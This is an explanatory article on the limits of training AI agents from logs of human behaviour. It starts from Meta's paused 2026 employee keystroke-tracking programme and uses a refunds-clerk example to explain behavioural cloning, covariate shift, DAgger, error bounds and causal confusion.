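# The limits of learning human intent from logs of human behaviour

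## What does a log of behaviour contain, and what is a learner meant to take from it?

Learning from behaviour means training an AI system on records of what people did, instead of having a programmer write rules or state a goal. The records can be clicks on a website, a driver's steering, a doctor's diagnoses or an office worker's keystrokes. Such a record, called a *behavioural log*, contains the situations a person met and the actions they took, but not their own account of why. Companies like logs because ordinary work produces many of them without anyone having to stop and explain their actions. But without that explanation, a log shows what someone did but is only indirect evidence of their *intent*, which is what they were trying to bring about.

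In April 2026 Meta started to collect a log of this kind from its US employees. Software installed on their work computers under its Model Capability Initiative captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took some screenshots, as Roytburg reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (2026). The software ran only on a list of work apps and websites. Neowin's *Backlash forces Meta to scale back employee keystroke tracking plans* gives Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VSCode and Meta's internal assistant, Metamate, as examples.

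Meta's stated purpose was to teach AI models basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. According to an internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), models did well at research and coding but still lacked these skills, and employees could help simply by doing their normal work. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a more ambitious goal, a future in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. In leaked audio of a company meeting, quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended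 the programme by saying that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things". He added that Meta's staff were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. His argument depends on employees' keystrokes reflecting their intelligence.

Staff objected at once, mostly over privacy. Some asked how the tool would avoid capturing health or financial details in Gmail, and Bosworth advised them not to check personal email at work. In an exchange published by Platformer, he told another employee that there was no opt-out on a work laptop. Others worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card numbers, or feared that the data would help to build their replacements. More than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap the programme, according to Business Standard. In June Meta relented slightly and let employees pause the recording for 30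 minutes at a time. It also offered full exemptions to remote workers short of bandwidth, people who regularly handle sensitive information, and people who could not keep a laptop on a charger (Tomolia, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*, 2026).

These concessions also changed the data. Exempting people who handle sensitive information removes their work from the log entirely, and an anonymous source quoted in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) expected staff to move most of their real computer use to other devices. Bosworth later complained, in an interview covered in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, that the programme was gathering too much of the same thing, when variety matters far more than volume for training a model.

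By then Meta had paused the programme. According to Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, it did so on Monday 22 June 2026 because anyone in the company could read sensitive employee data. A security notice that WIRED saw put the exposure at 45,000 database tables. Bosworth said that a researcher had put data in the wrong place and that no outsider had broken in; Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it. In mid-September Business Standard reported that Meta had suspended the programme without cancelling it, and that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether the data ever trained a model. The episode is therefore evidence of what a company hopes to get from a log, but not yet of how well agents built from one would work.

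The tables exposed in the leak contained full prompts and transcriptions, as well as private conversations and performance data. A prompt to an AI assistant is a request in the writer's own words, so parts of Meta's data came close to statements of intent. It is unclear how much of that wording a model would have received, because a June memo described in heise's *After protests* promised that the software would summarise activity and not keep the exact words typed. Much office work also leaves no such text, because people settle things in corridors, on the phone or in their heads.

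### The refunds clerk

Suppose an online shop employs a clerk to decide refund claims. The shop's written rule allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the clerk may make exceptions. For each claim, the screen shows the customer's message and photographs, the order, the price, the delivery date, the customer's earlier claims, and a score from the shop's fraud software, which estimates the chance that the claim is genuine. The clerk can approve the claim, refuse it or pass it to a supervisor. A log stores the screen, the keystrokes and each decision, but not the clerk's phone calls, the supervisor's passing remarks or the clerk's reasons.

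Researchers describe such a log in terms of situations, actions and policies. A *situation*, s, is what the clerk faces when choosing, though the log records only what the screen showed. An *action*, a, is what the clerk does next. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The probability of action a in situation s is usually written π(a | s). "Approve every claim under £15" is part of a policy, and so is "approve claims like this one nine times in ten".

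A *demonstration* is one recorded run of the task from start to finish, here a single claim from opening to closing. The person who gives it is called the *expert*, whether or not they do the task well. The number of decisions in one run is the *horizon*, H. If the clerk opens the order, checks the delivery date, looks at the photograph and approves the claim, H is 4. If each keystroke counts as a decision, the same claim may have a horizon of several hundred, so H depends on how finely the engineer divides the task.

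A *reward function* is a numerical description of an aim. It gives a score r(s, a) to each action in each situation, and the score of a whole run is the sum r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H). A reward function for the shop might subtract the amount paid out on each false claim and a further amount for each honest customer turned away. The clerk's log contains only situations and actions, with no reward function or scores.

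### Two ways to learn from the log

*Behavioural cloning* trains a program to predict the clerk's actions, without specifying or inferring the clerk's aim. The engineer divides the log into pairs, each consisting of a situation and the action the clerk took in it, and sets some pairs aside for testing. A neural network, which is a program with many adjustable numbers, takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the numbers to make the recorded actions more probable. The usual penalty for one pair is −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to the recorded action a in situation s. If the network assigns 0.9 to approval and 0.1 to refusal, the penalty is about 0.1 when the clerk approved and about 2.3 when the clerk refused. The engineer stops training when the average penalty on the set-aside pairs no longer falls, then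 uses the network on live claims, either taking the most probable action each time or drawing one at random according to the probabilities.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. The engineer chooses a family of candidate reward functions and a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how a person's aims produce actions, mistakes included. The program then works out what a person with each candidate aim would do and adjusts the candidate until its predictions match the log. For example, when a claim is for £40 goods, paying a false claim costs the shop £40, and refusing a genuine one costs it an unknown w pounds in lost custom. Suppose the behavioural model says that the clerk believes the fraud software's score and always picks the option with the lower expected cost. The clerk approves a claim with a 20% chance of being genuine. Paying it has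 an expected cost of 0.8 × £40 = £32 and refusing it costs 0.2 × w, so w must be more than £160. The clerk refuses another with a 10% chance, where paying would cost £36 and refusing costs 0.1 × w, so w must be less than £360. The method is attractive because the program can use a value from that range to work out a policy that also covers goods at prices the log never contained. But the range depends on the behavioural model being right. If the clerk approved the first claim by accident, that approval doesn't show that w is more than £160.

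### Three targets

Each procedure can serve three easily confused purposes: predicting the clerk's next action, doing the clerk's job well, and learning what the clerk or the employer wants.

Suppose the clerk approves 900 claims out of 1,000. A program that approves everything predicts the clerk correctly 90% of the time, but it is worthless as a refunds clerk. The shop pays somebody to look at claims because of the other 100, and dishonest customers would soon notice that every claim was being approved. Accuracy counts every decision equally, but the shop's losses come from only a few of them. Better prediction helps, but a program that matched the clerk on all 1,000 claims would also copy the clerk's mistakes. A program can also do the job well but predict the clerk badly. It may look at the photograph before the order when the clerk does the reverse, or catch a false claim that the clerk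 missed, and each of these counts as an error on the set-aside pairs.

A program can also do the job well without knowing what anybody wants. Suppose a program handles claims as well as the shop could ask, and approves everything under £15 without a check because the clerk always did. The shop might want this because a check takes five minutes of paid time, which is not worth it for £15, or because the owner thinks it rude to quarrel with customers over small sums. As long as people do the checking, both reasons lead to the same decisions, so the program doesn't need to distinguish them. But programs like this one make checking cheap, and once software can check a claim for a fraction of a penny, only the owner's concern for manners would justify skipping the check. The program's excellent record gives it no basis for deciding which reason the shop had.

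Knowing what the employer wants also doesn't make someone good at the job. A trainee on their first morning may have been told everything the employer wants and still not recognise a doctored photograph.

The purposes also need different tests. To test prediction, the engineer needs only the part of the log set aside at the start, which takes almost no extra work. To test whether a program does the job well, somebody must decide what counts as a good result, and the shop must then let the program handle claims and count the results. Testing whether the program has learned what the shop wants takes still more work, because someone has to ask the people concerned or see what the program does when circumstances change. Since the first test is by far the easiest, it is always tempting to report its result as if it settled the other two questions.

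For Meta's stated purpose, the three nearly coincide. A person who opens a dropdown menu of countries and picks Portugal almost certainly wanted Portugal, and a model that predicts the click has more or less done the task. It seems quite likely that logs can teach this. But for an agent that is to "primarily do the work", choosing what to do matters more than handling the menu. Such an agent would not depend on the log alone, because current models learn first from vast amounts of text, including a lot about refunds, consumer law and annoyed customers. A model can use that text to fill many of the log's gaps with sensible guesses. However, those guesses are about shops in general, and whether this shop waives small claims out of thrift or courtesy depends on its owner.

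### Whose intent?

In the refunds case, at least three people want something. The customer wants the money. The employer wants to keep honest customers and pay few false claims. The clerk may share the employer's aim, but also wants to meet the day's quota, avoid being shouted at and leave at five. At 4.55 p.m. the clerk approves a doubtful £60 claim without opening the photograph. This suits the clerk and the customer, but perhaps not the employer, and the log records it like any other approval.

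Because the clerk performed the actions, the log is mainly evidence of the clerk's intent. It reflects the employer's intent only as far as the clerk understood it and chose to carry it out. Its only evidence of the customer's intent is a typed message, which may be untrue. Cloning the clerk therefore reproduces the way the clerk balanced the three parties' aims, including choices the employer would have forbidden had it known. An employer who wants the program to serve the company's aims has to supply them from a source other than the log. How the program should treat the customer also depends partly on consumer law, which neither the clerk nor the employer can set aside.

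Meta's programme adds one more person, the eventual user. The spokesperson told Roytburg that the agents were meant "to help people complete everyday tasks using computers". Most of those people do not work at Meta. Recordings of Meta's engineers are evidence of how those engineers work, on their employer's machines and for its purposes. A dentist who asks the same agent to sort out a supplier's invoice may use the same menus for a quite different purpose.

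## Why do small copying errors lead a learner into situations the log does not show?

A program can predict the refunds clerk's next action very accurately and still handle whole claims badly. The engineer measures its accuracy on screens that the clerk reached. Once the program works alone, its own actions determine which screens come next, and some of those screens never appeared in the log.

Suppose a customer has bought a lamp and a kettle, and writes that the lamp arrived broken. The program opens the kettle's order by mistake. The clerk hardly ever did that, so the log has almost no examples of a message about a lamp beside an order for a kettle, and the program's next guess is less reliable than usual. It asks for a photograph of the kettle. The customer replies angrily with a picture of an undamaged kettle, a situation even rarer in the log, and the program refuses the claim. A clerk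 who had opened the wrong order would have closed it and opened the other one. The log has few examples of this two-click correction because a careful clerk rarely needs to make it.

Researchers call this problem *covariate shift*, meaning that the situations in the training log differ from those the learner meets when it acts. Most methods for training a predictor rely on the two being alike. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that cloning breaks this condition, because the learner's actions influence its future inputs.

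A longer log does not necessarily help. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports tests of cloning on a racing game, Super Tux Kart. A program learned to steer from a person driving on a floating track, where a kart that strays too far falls off. Training it on more of the person's laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. A similar problem arose in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no example of what to do when Mario was already pressed against one, and it often stayed stuck there.

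### How much can a small error rate cost?

Ross and Bagnell give an upper limit on the points a learner can lose through copying errors. Let each decision earn between 0 and 1 point, so a run of H decisions earns at most H points. Let ε be the learner's error rate, the average chance, over the H decisions, that its action differs from the expert's in a situation the expert reached. An engineer can estimate ε from the part of the log set aside for testing.

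If the learner and the expert work on the same claim and chance events turn out the same for both, they face the same situations until the learner first departs from what the expert does. Until then ε applies, so the chance of a departure somewhere in the run is at most ε × H. After a departure ε no longer applies, because the learner may be in a situation the expert never faced. At worst it loses all H points in the run. The expected loss is therefore at most εH × H, or εH².

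With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chance of a departure is at most 0.1, and the bound on the expected loss is 10 points out of 100. If each error lost only the one point at stake in that decision, the expected loss would be at most 0.1 points. Doubling the horizon to 200 raises the bound to 40 points out of 200, so the share of the run at risk doubles from 10% to 20%. An engineer who counts every keystroke as a decision therefore needs a much lower error rate per decision for the same guarantee.

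The learner loses the full 10 points only if all the errors fall on the first decision, where a 10% chance of a mistake would put the whole run at risk. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) considers a more even case, in which the learner has the same chance ε of going wrong at every step and earns nothing once it does. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and that error loses the remaining H − t + 1 points. Multiplying the two and summing over all steps, with H = 100 and ε = 0.001, gives an expected loss of about 4.9 points, roughly half the bound.

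Even that is pessimistic for many tasks, since most errors don't ruin everything that follows. Cloning also doesn't necessarily produce the worst policy that an error rate of ε allows. Ross and Bagnell constructed a task in which a policy with that error rate has a loss that grows with H², but Rajaraman and colleagues observe that cloning copies the expert perfectly on this task after a single demonstration.

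### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

If the trouble is that the log lacks certain situations, an obvious remedy is to go and get them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
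4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again, and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert may take some of the actions so that a poor first policy doesn't spend all its time in hopeless situations. At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that did best in testing.

On the floating track, the DAgger policy almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after fifteen. In Mario, it learned to get unstuck because its data now included moments when it had been stuck. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on reading handwritten words one letter at a time. In that task, a mistake does little to change what the learner sees next, because the previous guess is only a small part of the next input, and DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

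How much DAgger can help depends on how much harm a mistake does when a competent person takes over straight afterwards. Theorists measure this with the *recoverability parameter*, μ. It is the largest drop in an expert's total future points that a single wrong action can cause, in any situation, if the expert acts normally from then on. A clerk who opens the wrong order loses a few seconds' work, but a £900 payment to a fraudster is much harder to put right.

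The DAgger bound comes from handing the run over to the learner one decision at a time. Suppose the learner makes the first 20 decisions in one run and the first 21 in another, and the expert finishes both. The two runs can differ in value only if the learner gets decision 21 wrong, and then by at most μ. Adding up these differences over all H handovers gives a loss of at most μεH, which is 0.1 × μ in the example. If one wrong action loses at most 2 points, the bound falls from 10 points to 0.2. If one wrong action can lose all the points in the run, μ is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

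Here ε instead means the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, and getting it down to 0.001 may be much harder than on the clerk's tidy screens. DAgger's full guarantee also includes a term that does not grow with H. The number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to μH, and each round takes up the expert's time. A company that has only a stored log cannot run DAgger, and software that quietly records people at work, as Meta's did, collects only the data for step 1. To go further, somebody would have to show the clerk a stream of claims that the learner has partly botched and ask what to do with each.

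### When is the log enough?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that querying the expert has a smaller advantage over cloning than it had seemed. For more than a decade, researchers had usually concluded from these bounds that cloning scales badly with the length of a task and that querying fixes this. The paper considers an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, and a learner that uses one shared policy for all steps, as a single neural network does. It also assumes that the learner could represent the expert's policy. If the engineer then trains with the usual penalty, −log π(a | s), known as *logarithmic loss*, the expected shortfall grows only in proportion to H.

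Their main idea is to count runs that contain an error instead of counting wrong decisions. With H = 100, an error rate ε of 0.001 could mean that one run in ten contains a single error, or that one run in a thousand is wrong from beginning to end. The loss could reach 10 points in the first case, because a tenth of all runs are at risk, but it cannot exceed 0.1 in the second. Ross and Bagnell's bound has to allow for the first case because ε alone does not distinguish the two.

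A simplified example shows why the number of spoilt runs need not grow with the horizon, H. Suppose the engineer has a million candidate policies, one of which is exactly the clerk's, and discards every candidate that disagrees with the log anywhere. A candidate that departs from the clerk in 1% of runs has a 99% chance of matching one recorded run, but almost no chance of matching all 10,000. With 10,000 runs, the engineer can be 99% confident that every remaining candidate departs from the clerk in fewer than 0.2% of runs. This figure does not depend on H, because each recorded run tests all its decisions together. A spoilt run loses at most H points, so the expected loss is below 0.2 points for H = 100 and below 0.4 for H = 200.

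Foster and colleagues prove the corresponding result for logarithmic loss. For a finite set of |Π| candidates and n recorded runs, the performance loss is at most 8H × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. They prefer logarithmic loss partly because real training never fits the log perfectly. If the training penalty only counts wrong actions, a small leftover error can make the performance loss grow with H² again, but an equally small error in logarithmic loss cannot.

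They also show that querying cannot do better in general. They construct a task with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, where a wrong action loses only one point. Every method, including those that query the expert, has a loss of at least some constant times H/n on this task. DAgger can still do better in particular cases. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, the number of candidates multiplies with every added step, cloning's loss again grows with H², and querying helps whenever mistakes are recoverable. Querying also helps when the expert's first move is very hard to copy but easy to correct afterwards, because the learner can learn the correction instead of the first move.

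The result is weaker for experts whose choices vary, such as a clerk who may approve nine out of ten identical claims and reject the tenth for no recorded reason. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed for such experts can still grow with H², and that querying does not remove this worst case.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beamrider, a player shoots enemies. They varied the horizon, H, from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the points so that the expert's average total stayed at 1. As H grew, the clone's shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider. With this rescaling, a constant shortfall means that the unscaled loss grows in proportion to H. In a small driving game, the shortfall grew slightly with H.

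In the language test, a small language model had to complete strings of brackets so that every opening bracket was closed in the right order. This time the shortfall did rise with H. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to longer strings requiring a more complicated policy, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did grow with length. Their explanation seems fair, but it makes the theorem less reassuring, because long office tasks are usually more complicated than short ones.

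These results depend heavily on the assumption that the learner's set of policies contains the expert's. The experiments met it by design, because each expert was a neural network and each clone was a fresh network of the same shape. Nobody can guarantee this for a refunds clerk, because the program may be too small to represent what the clerk does or may lack information the clerk had. If the best available policy still gets 0.1% of decisions wrong, more logs won't remove those errors. Foster and colleagues confirm that with the plain error-counting penalty, the points lost to such errors can again grow in proportion to H², which brings back the loss of 10 points out of 100. Their theory allows a better guarantee if the best policy comes close to the expert over whole runs, but this is harder to achieve than a low error rate per decision.

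### Steering is harder than choosing from a menu

All these bounds are based on counting disagreements, which makes sense when the choice is to approve, refuse or pass to a supervisor. But a driver's steering angle can take any value in a range, and a learner will almost never match it exactly. The learner could always be within a hundredth of a degree and still disagree with the driver at every moment. Its error rate would then be 1, and the bounds would not rule out the largest possible loss.

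Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the errors instead, and found that they can grow exponentially with H. This can happen even when the system is *stable*, meaning that the effect of any push dies away by itself, and stays stable under the expert's corrections. They construct tasks for learners whose policies are smooth and memoryless, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. On these tasks, the error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at H = 100 and about 17,000 at H = 200.

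The proof uses two machines that need opposite corrections when they drift sideways. Each machine has its own expert, whose corrections would make the other machine unstable. The experts do not drift sideways in the relevant part of the recordings, so the recordings look the same for both machines. A learner that copies the recorded behaviour smoothly must still respond when its own small error pushes it sideways. Any correction it adopts makes the drift worse on at least one of the machines, where the drift then multiplies at each step. Doing nothing would be safe on either machine, but a learner that did nothing would fail to copy the expert on the recorded part.

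In a simulation built on this construction, the clone's score on held-out data improved during training while its performance got worse. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies. The task was designed to be difficult, so the result doesn't estimate how well robots usually perform, but it does show that a falling test error can be quite misleading. The problem is worse when the machine is unstable without an expert's control, because the error can then double at every step, up to a ceiling, for any learner that has only the expert's recordings.

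Simchowitz and colleagues also found that ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) turned this into practical advice in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, where they analyse two techniques that robotics engineers already use.

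In *action chunking*, the policy chooses a short sequence of actions and carries out all of them before observing the situation again. In a stable system, this gives small disturbances time to die away before the learner can react badly to them. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, which can still be fairly short, the error in use stays within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the task runs. In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, carrying out several actions at a time greatly raised the success rate, while predicting several and using only the first did not. Chunking severely hurt performance in HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal that is not stable by itself.

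One recommendation for unstable systems is to make the demonstrations more varied. The engineer adds random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but records the actions the expert intended. A driver whose steering wheel is nudged occasionally will produce many examples of how to recover. When the engineer mixes these runs with ordinary ones, the guaranteed error grows at most in proportion to the horizon, provided that the expert can recover from small pushes and the system responds smoothly. In HalfCheetah, this did about as well as DAgger-style methods, even though the engineer collected all the data beforehand and never consulted the expert about the learner's mistakes. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the result.

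In an ordinary behavioural log, nobody deliberately nudges people off course, though interruptions and other people's mistakes sometimes have the same effect. The lack of deliberate nudges is a technical reason to agree with Bosworth's complaint that Meta was collecting too much of the same thing. The exemptions and pauses could also have removed some of the recoveries a learner most needs.

### Do language-model agents drift too?

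Agents built on language models choose among discrete words and commands, so the exponential results for continuous actions do not carry over directly. But their runs are long, and at every turn the model reads its own earlier output, including its mistakes. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared ways of training such agents to fix software bugs, with a stronger model as the expert. They found the situations a student model reached grew steadily less like the expert's as a run went on.

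The researchers trained some students on complete runs by the expert, which is ordinary cloning. For others, the student began the task and the expert took over at a random point within the first 30 turns. These students learned only from the expert's part, and only from runs whose final repair passed the software's tests. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, then the expert found and fixed it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects, students trained on the takeover data scored higher than those trained on complete expert runs, by a relative 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion.

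Training on runs that the student had carried out alone did not bring the same gain, and could make the student markedly worse even when all those runs had succeeded. Weak models tend to get into loops, such as reading the same file over and over, and a successful run can still contain many of these loops. The gain therefore came from combining the situations the student reached with the expert's actions, much as DAgger does.

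Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, they randomly picked either the student or the teacher to act, picking the teacher less often as training went on. The teacher also gave its preferred action at every turn, and the student trained on those actions. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. These scores are modest by current standards, but they were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points above the best rival method they tried. In that method, the student worked alone and learned to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities. Training on the teacher's recorded runs did no better than that rival.

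These results are consistent with Foster and colleagues, who said only that querying cannot help in general under their assumptions. A student with 4 billion numbers probably cannot reproduce a much larger teacher exactly, so the assumption about the learner's policies very likely fails here, and querying could still help. In both studies, though, the expert was another AI model that could answer thousands of questions. Getting the same corrections from office workers would cost far more than recording their work.

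### Would a perfect copy know what the clerk wanted?

Even if all these remedies worked, and the program did exactly what the clerk would have done in every situation, it would still not have learned the clerk's aim. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's bounds hold for any way of scoring each action between 0 and 1, and the program doesn't need the scores to learn. A program that copies the clerk perfectly gets the same total score as the clerk under every such scoring, so its success is no evidence about which scoring reflects the clerk's aim.

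If the clerk refuses every claim with a blurred photograph, for example, the perfect copy refuses them too. The clerk may believe that blurring is a sign of fraud, or may have misread the shop's rule about photographs and would stop refusing these claims if told of the mistake. DAgger would not help the engineer tell which, because the engineer asks the clerk only what to do with each claim, and the clerk would say to refuse it in either case.

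## Why can recording more make the copy worse?

When a program trained to copy a refunds clerk makes mistakes, recording more of the clerk's screen sometimes helps, because the program may lack something the clerk could see. Recording more can also make the program worse, because the extra material may include consequences of the clerk's decision as well as reasons for it.

Suppose the clerk always types a short note, such as "faulty, refund", before clicking the approve button. If the log includes the notes field, a program can predict the click almost perfectly from the note. On a live claim, the field starts empty and the program has to write the note itself, so the hard part is getting the first word right. That word is one action among dozens, so a program can get it wrong quite often and still have an excellent average score.

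A copy suffers from *causal confusion* when it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action in the log but did not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the term and explains it with the example of a light on a car's dashboard.

### The brake light

Two programs learn to drive by copying the same driver. One receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

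Suppose a camera records 12 frames a second, and the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. The driver is then braking in 36 of each minute's 720 frames. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts to brake and goes off one frame after the driver stops. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong in only two frames a minute, and agrees with the driver in 99.7% of frames. But a program that follows this rule on the road never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

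Testing the program on frames set aside from the log doesn't reveal the problem, because the same driver's braking turned the light on in those frames too, and the rule again scores 99.7%. Relying on the scores can even lead an engineer to pick the wrong program, the one that never brakes. A program that looks for pedestrians has to recognise them at dusk and guess the exact moment when the driver reacts, so it might disagree with the driver in five or ten frames a minute and score lower.

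### What if someone else switched on the light?

In this example the driver is braking in 35 of the 36 frames where the light is on, so p(brake | light on) is about 97%. This is the probability of an action *given* a situation, and an engineer can estimate it by counting frames in the log.

Now suppose a mechanic rewires the light to come on at random. The driver is watching the road and would still brake in 5% of frames, whether the light was on or off. Researchers write this probability as p(brake | do(light on)), where "do" means that someone set the light from outside instead of letting it come on in the usual way. In general, p(action | do(situation)) is the chance that the expert would take the action if somebody else had set up the situation.

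When a program drives the car itself, its own actions turn on the light, so it has changed what controls the light, much as the mechanic did. De Haan and colleagues therefore argue that a clone stays reliable only if it matches p(action | do(situation)). They also prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner that matches it everywhere must have correctly identified what causes the expert's actions.

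"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested how much damage a useless cue can do by adding one to each of five standard test problems. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and the other three problems are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned by trial and error. One set of learners was given the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a digit printed on the screen in the Atari games. The other set got random noise in place of the extra number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the ordinary screen in the Atari games. Both sets used the same kind of network and the same demonstrations.

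An expert often repeats its last action, so including the previous action made the next one easier to predict. All the learners had almost no error on held-out data. When they performed the task themselves, the learners without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the learner that saw the previous action as a digit on its screen predicted held-out actions better than the learner that didn't, but played worse.

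### Better predictions, more collisions

In these tests the researchers added the misleading cue deliberately. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) ran into a similar problem by accident in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by imitating the game's own navigation system, using 2.5 million recorded frames. Each network received the view from a dashboard camera and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions the plan also showed where the car itself had recently been. This seemingly useful history also reveals what the driver has just been doing.

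| | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

*Perplexity* here is the average of the usual training penalty, so lower is better. The two scores correspond to a typical probability for the expert's action of about 43% with history and 37% without. An intervention is when the game's own driver took over because the car had been stuck or stationary for 30 seconds. The network with history therefore predicted the expert's actions better, but it drove only about half as far between interventions and had almost twice as many collisions.

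Collision rates varied a lot from run to run, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But history had the same effect when the plan always had north at the top, improving perplexity from 0.969 to 0.853 but cutting the distance from 235.85 to 96.70. Wang and colleagues had pushed the expert off course every 30 seconds to collect examples of recovery, but these examples did not prevent the failure.

They attributed the result to cloning's tendency to fit the expert's data too closely. De Haan and colleagues reprinted the figures as strong evidence of causal confusion. That reading seems reasonable, though we can't tell from the driving scores alone what information the network used from the history.

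### Trying out different sets of causes

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy in three steps:

1. Divide the situation into separate features, such as position, speed and previous action. Any of them may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so n features give 2ⁿ possible sets of causes.
2. Train a single network to work with all these sets. For each training example, pick a set at random, blank out every feature outside it, tell the network which set it has, and train it to predict the expert's action.
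3. Choose the best set, either by questioning the expert or by trial runs.

For the Atari games, another network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty numbers already have more than a billion possible subsets, too many to train a separate policy for each or test them one by one. The search instead estimates how much each number contributes and combines the estimates.

To question the expert, the engineer runs the network with different sets of inputs and looks for situations where they lead to very different actions. For example, if a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off, a policy that uses only the light would drive on, while one that responds to the pedestrian would brake. The engineer asks the expert what to do in such situations and favours the sets that lead to the action the expert chose.

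In trial runs, the engineer lets the network attempt the task with different sets of features and records the total reward of each run. Later runs more often use the features that seem to raise the reward.

Either way, the engineer needs more than the log. A model that watches the light and one that watches the pedestrian would take nearly the same actions in the recorded frames, so the recordings give little reason to prefer one over the other. The engineer can ask an expert questions only if one is still available, and can do trial runs only with somewhere safe to fail and a way to score the result.

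Statistical methods can fail to find the causes in the log. In MountainCar, De Haan and colleagues tried a standard method that tests whether a feature still helps to predict the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. On their own, the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the action, and the useless cue carried 0.65. Given the previous situation and action, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, so the method would identify none of them as a cause. It fails because the car's last position, speed and action exactly determine its current position and speed. The current values therefore add no new information, even though the expert is using them.

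With trial runs, the remedy found the right causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched the scores of a learner that used the same compressed screens without the digit. Asking the expert questions also worked in MountainCar and Hopper, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands for Hopper. But it did not help in the Atari games, and the researchers suspect this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward.

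Trial runs have a drawback for learning intent, though, because they pick out features that help to earn reward, and the expert may have used different ones. If the clerk refuses claims with blurred photographs only because of the misread rule, trial runs scored by the shop's profits could lead the program to ignore the blur. The program would then work better for the shop but be a less accurate guide to why the clerk refused those claims.

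*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the trial-run version to ACT, a more recent method of cloning robot movements. In the simulation, one robot arm picks up a red cube and hands it to another arm. Six other cubes lay in fixed places throughout the demonstrations. When the researchers removed those cubes, ordinary ACT's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, even though the scene was simpler. With the remedy, the rate was 82%. They also tried varying the colour and position of the spare cubes during training. The success rate was then 91% when the number of cubes ranged evenly from one to six, but only 34% when every scene had six.

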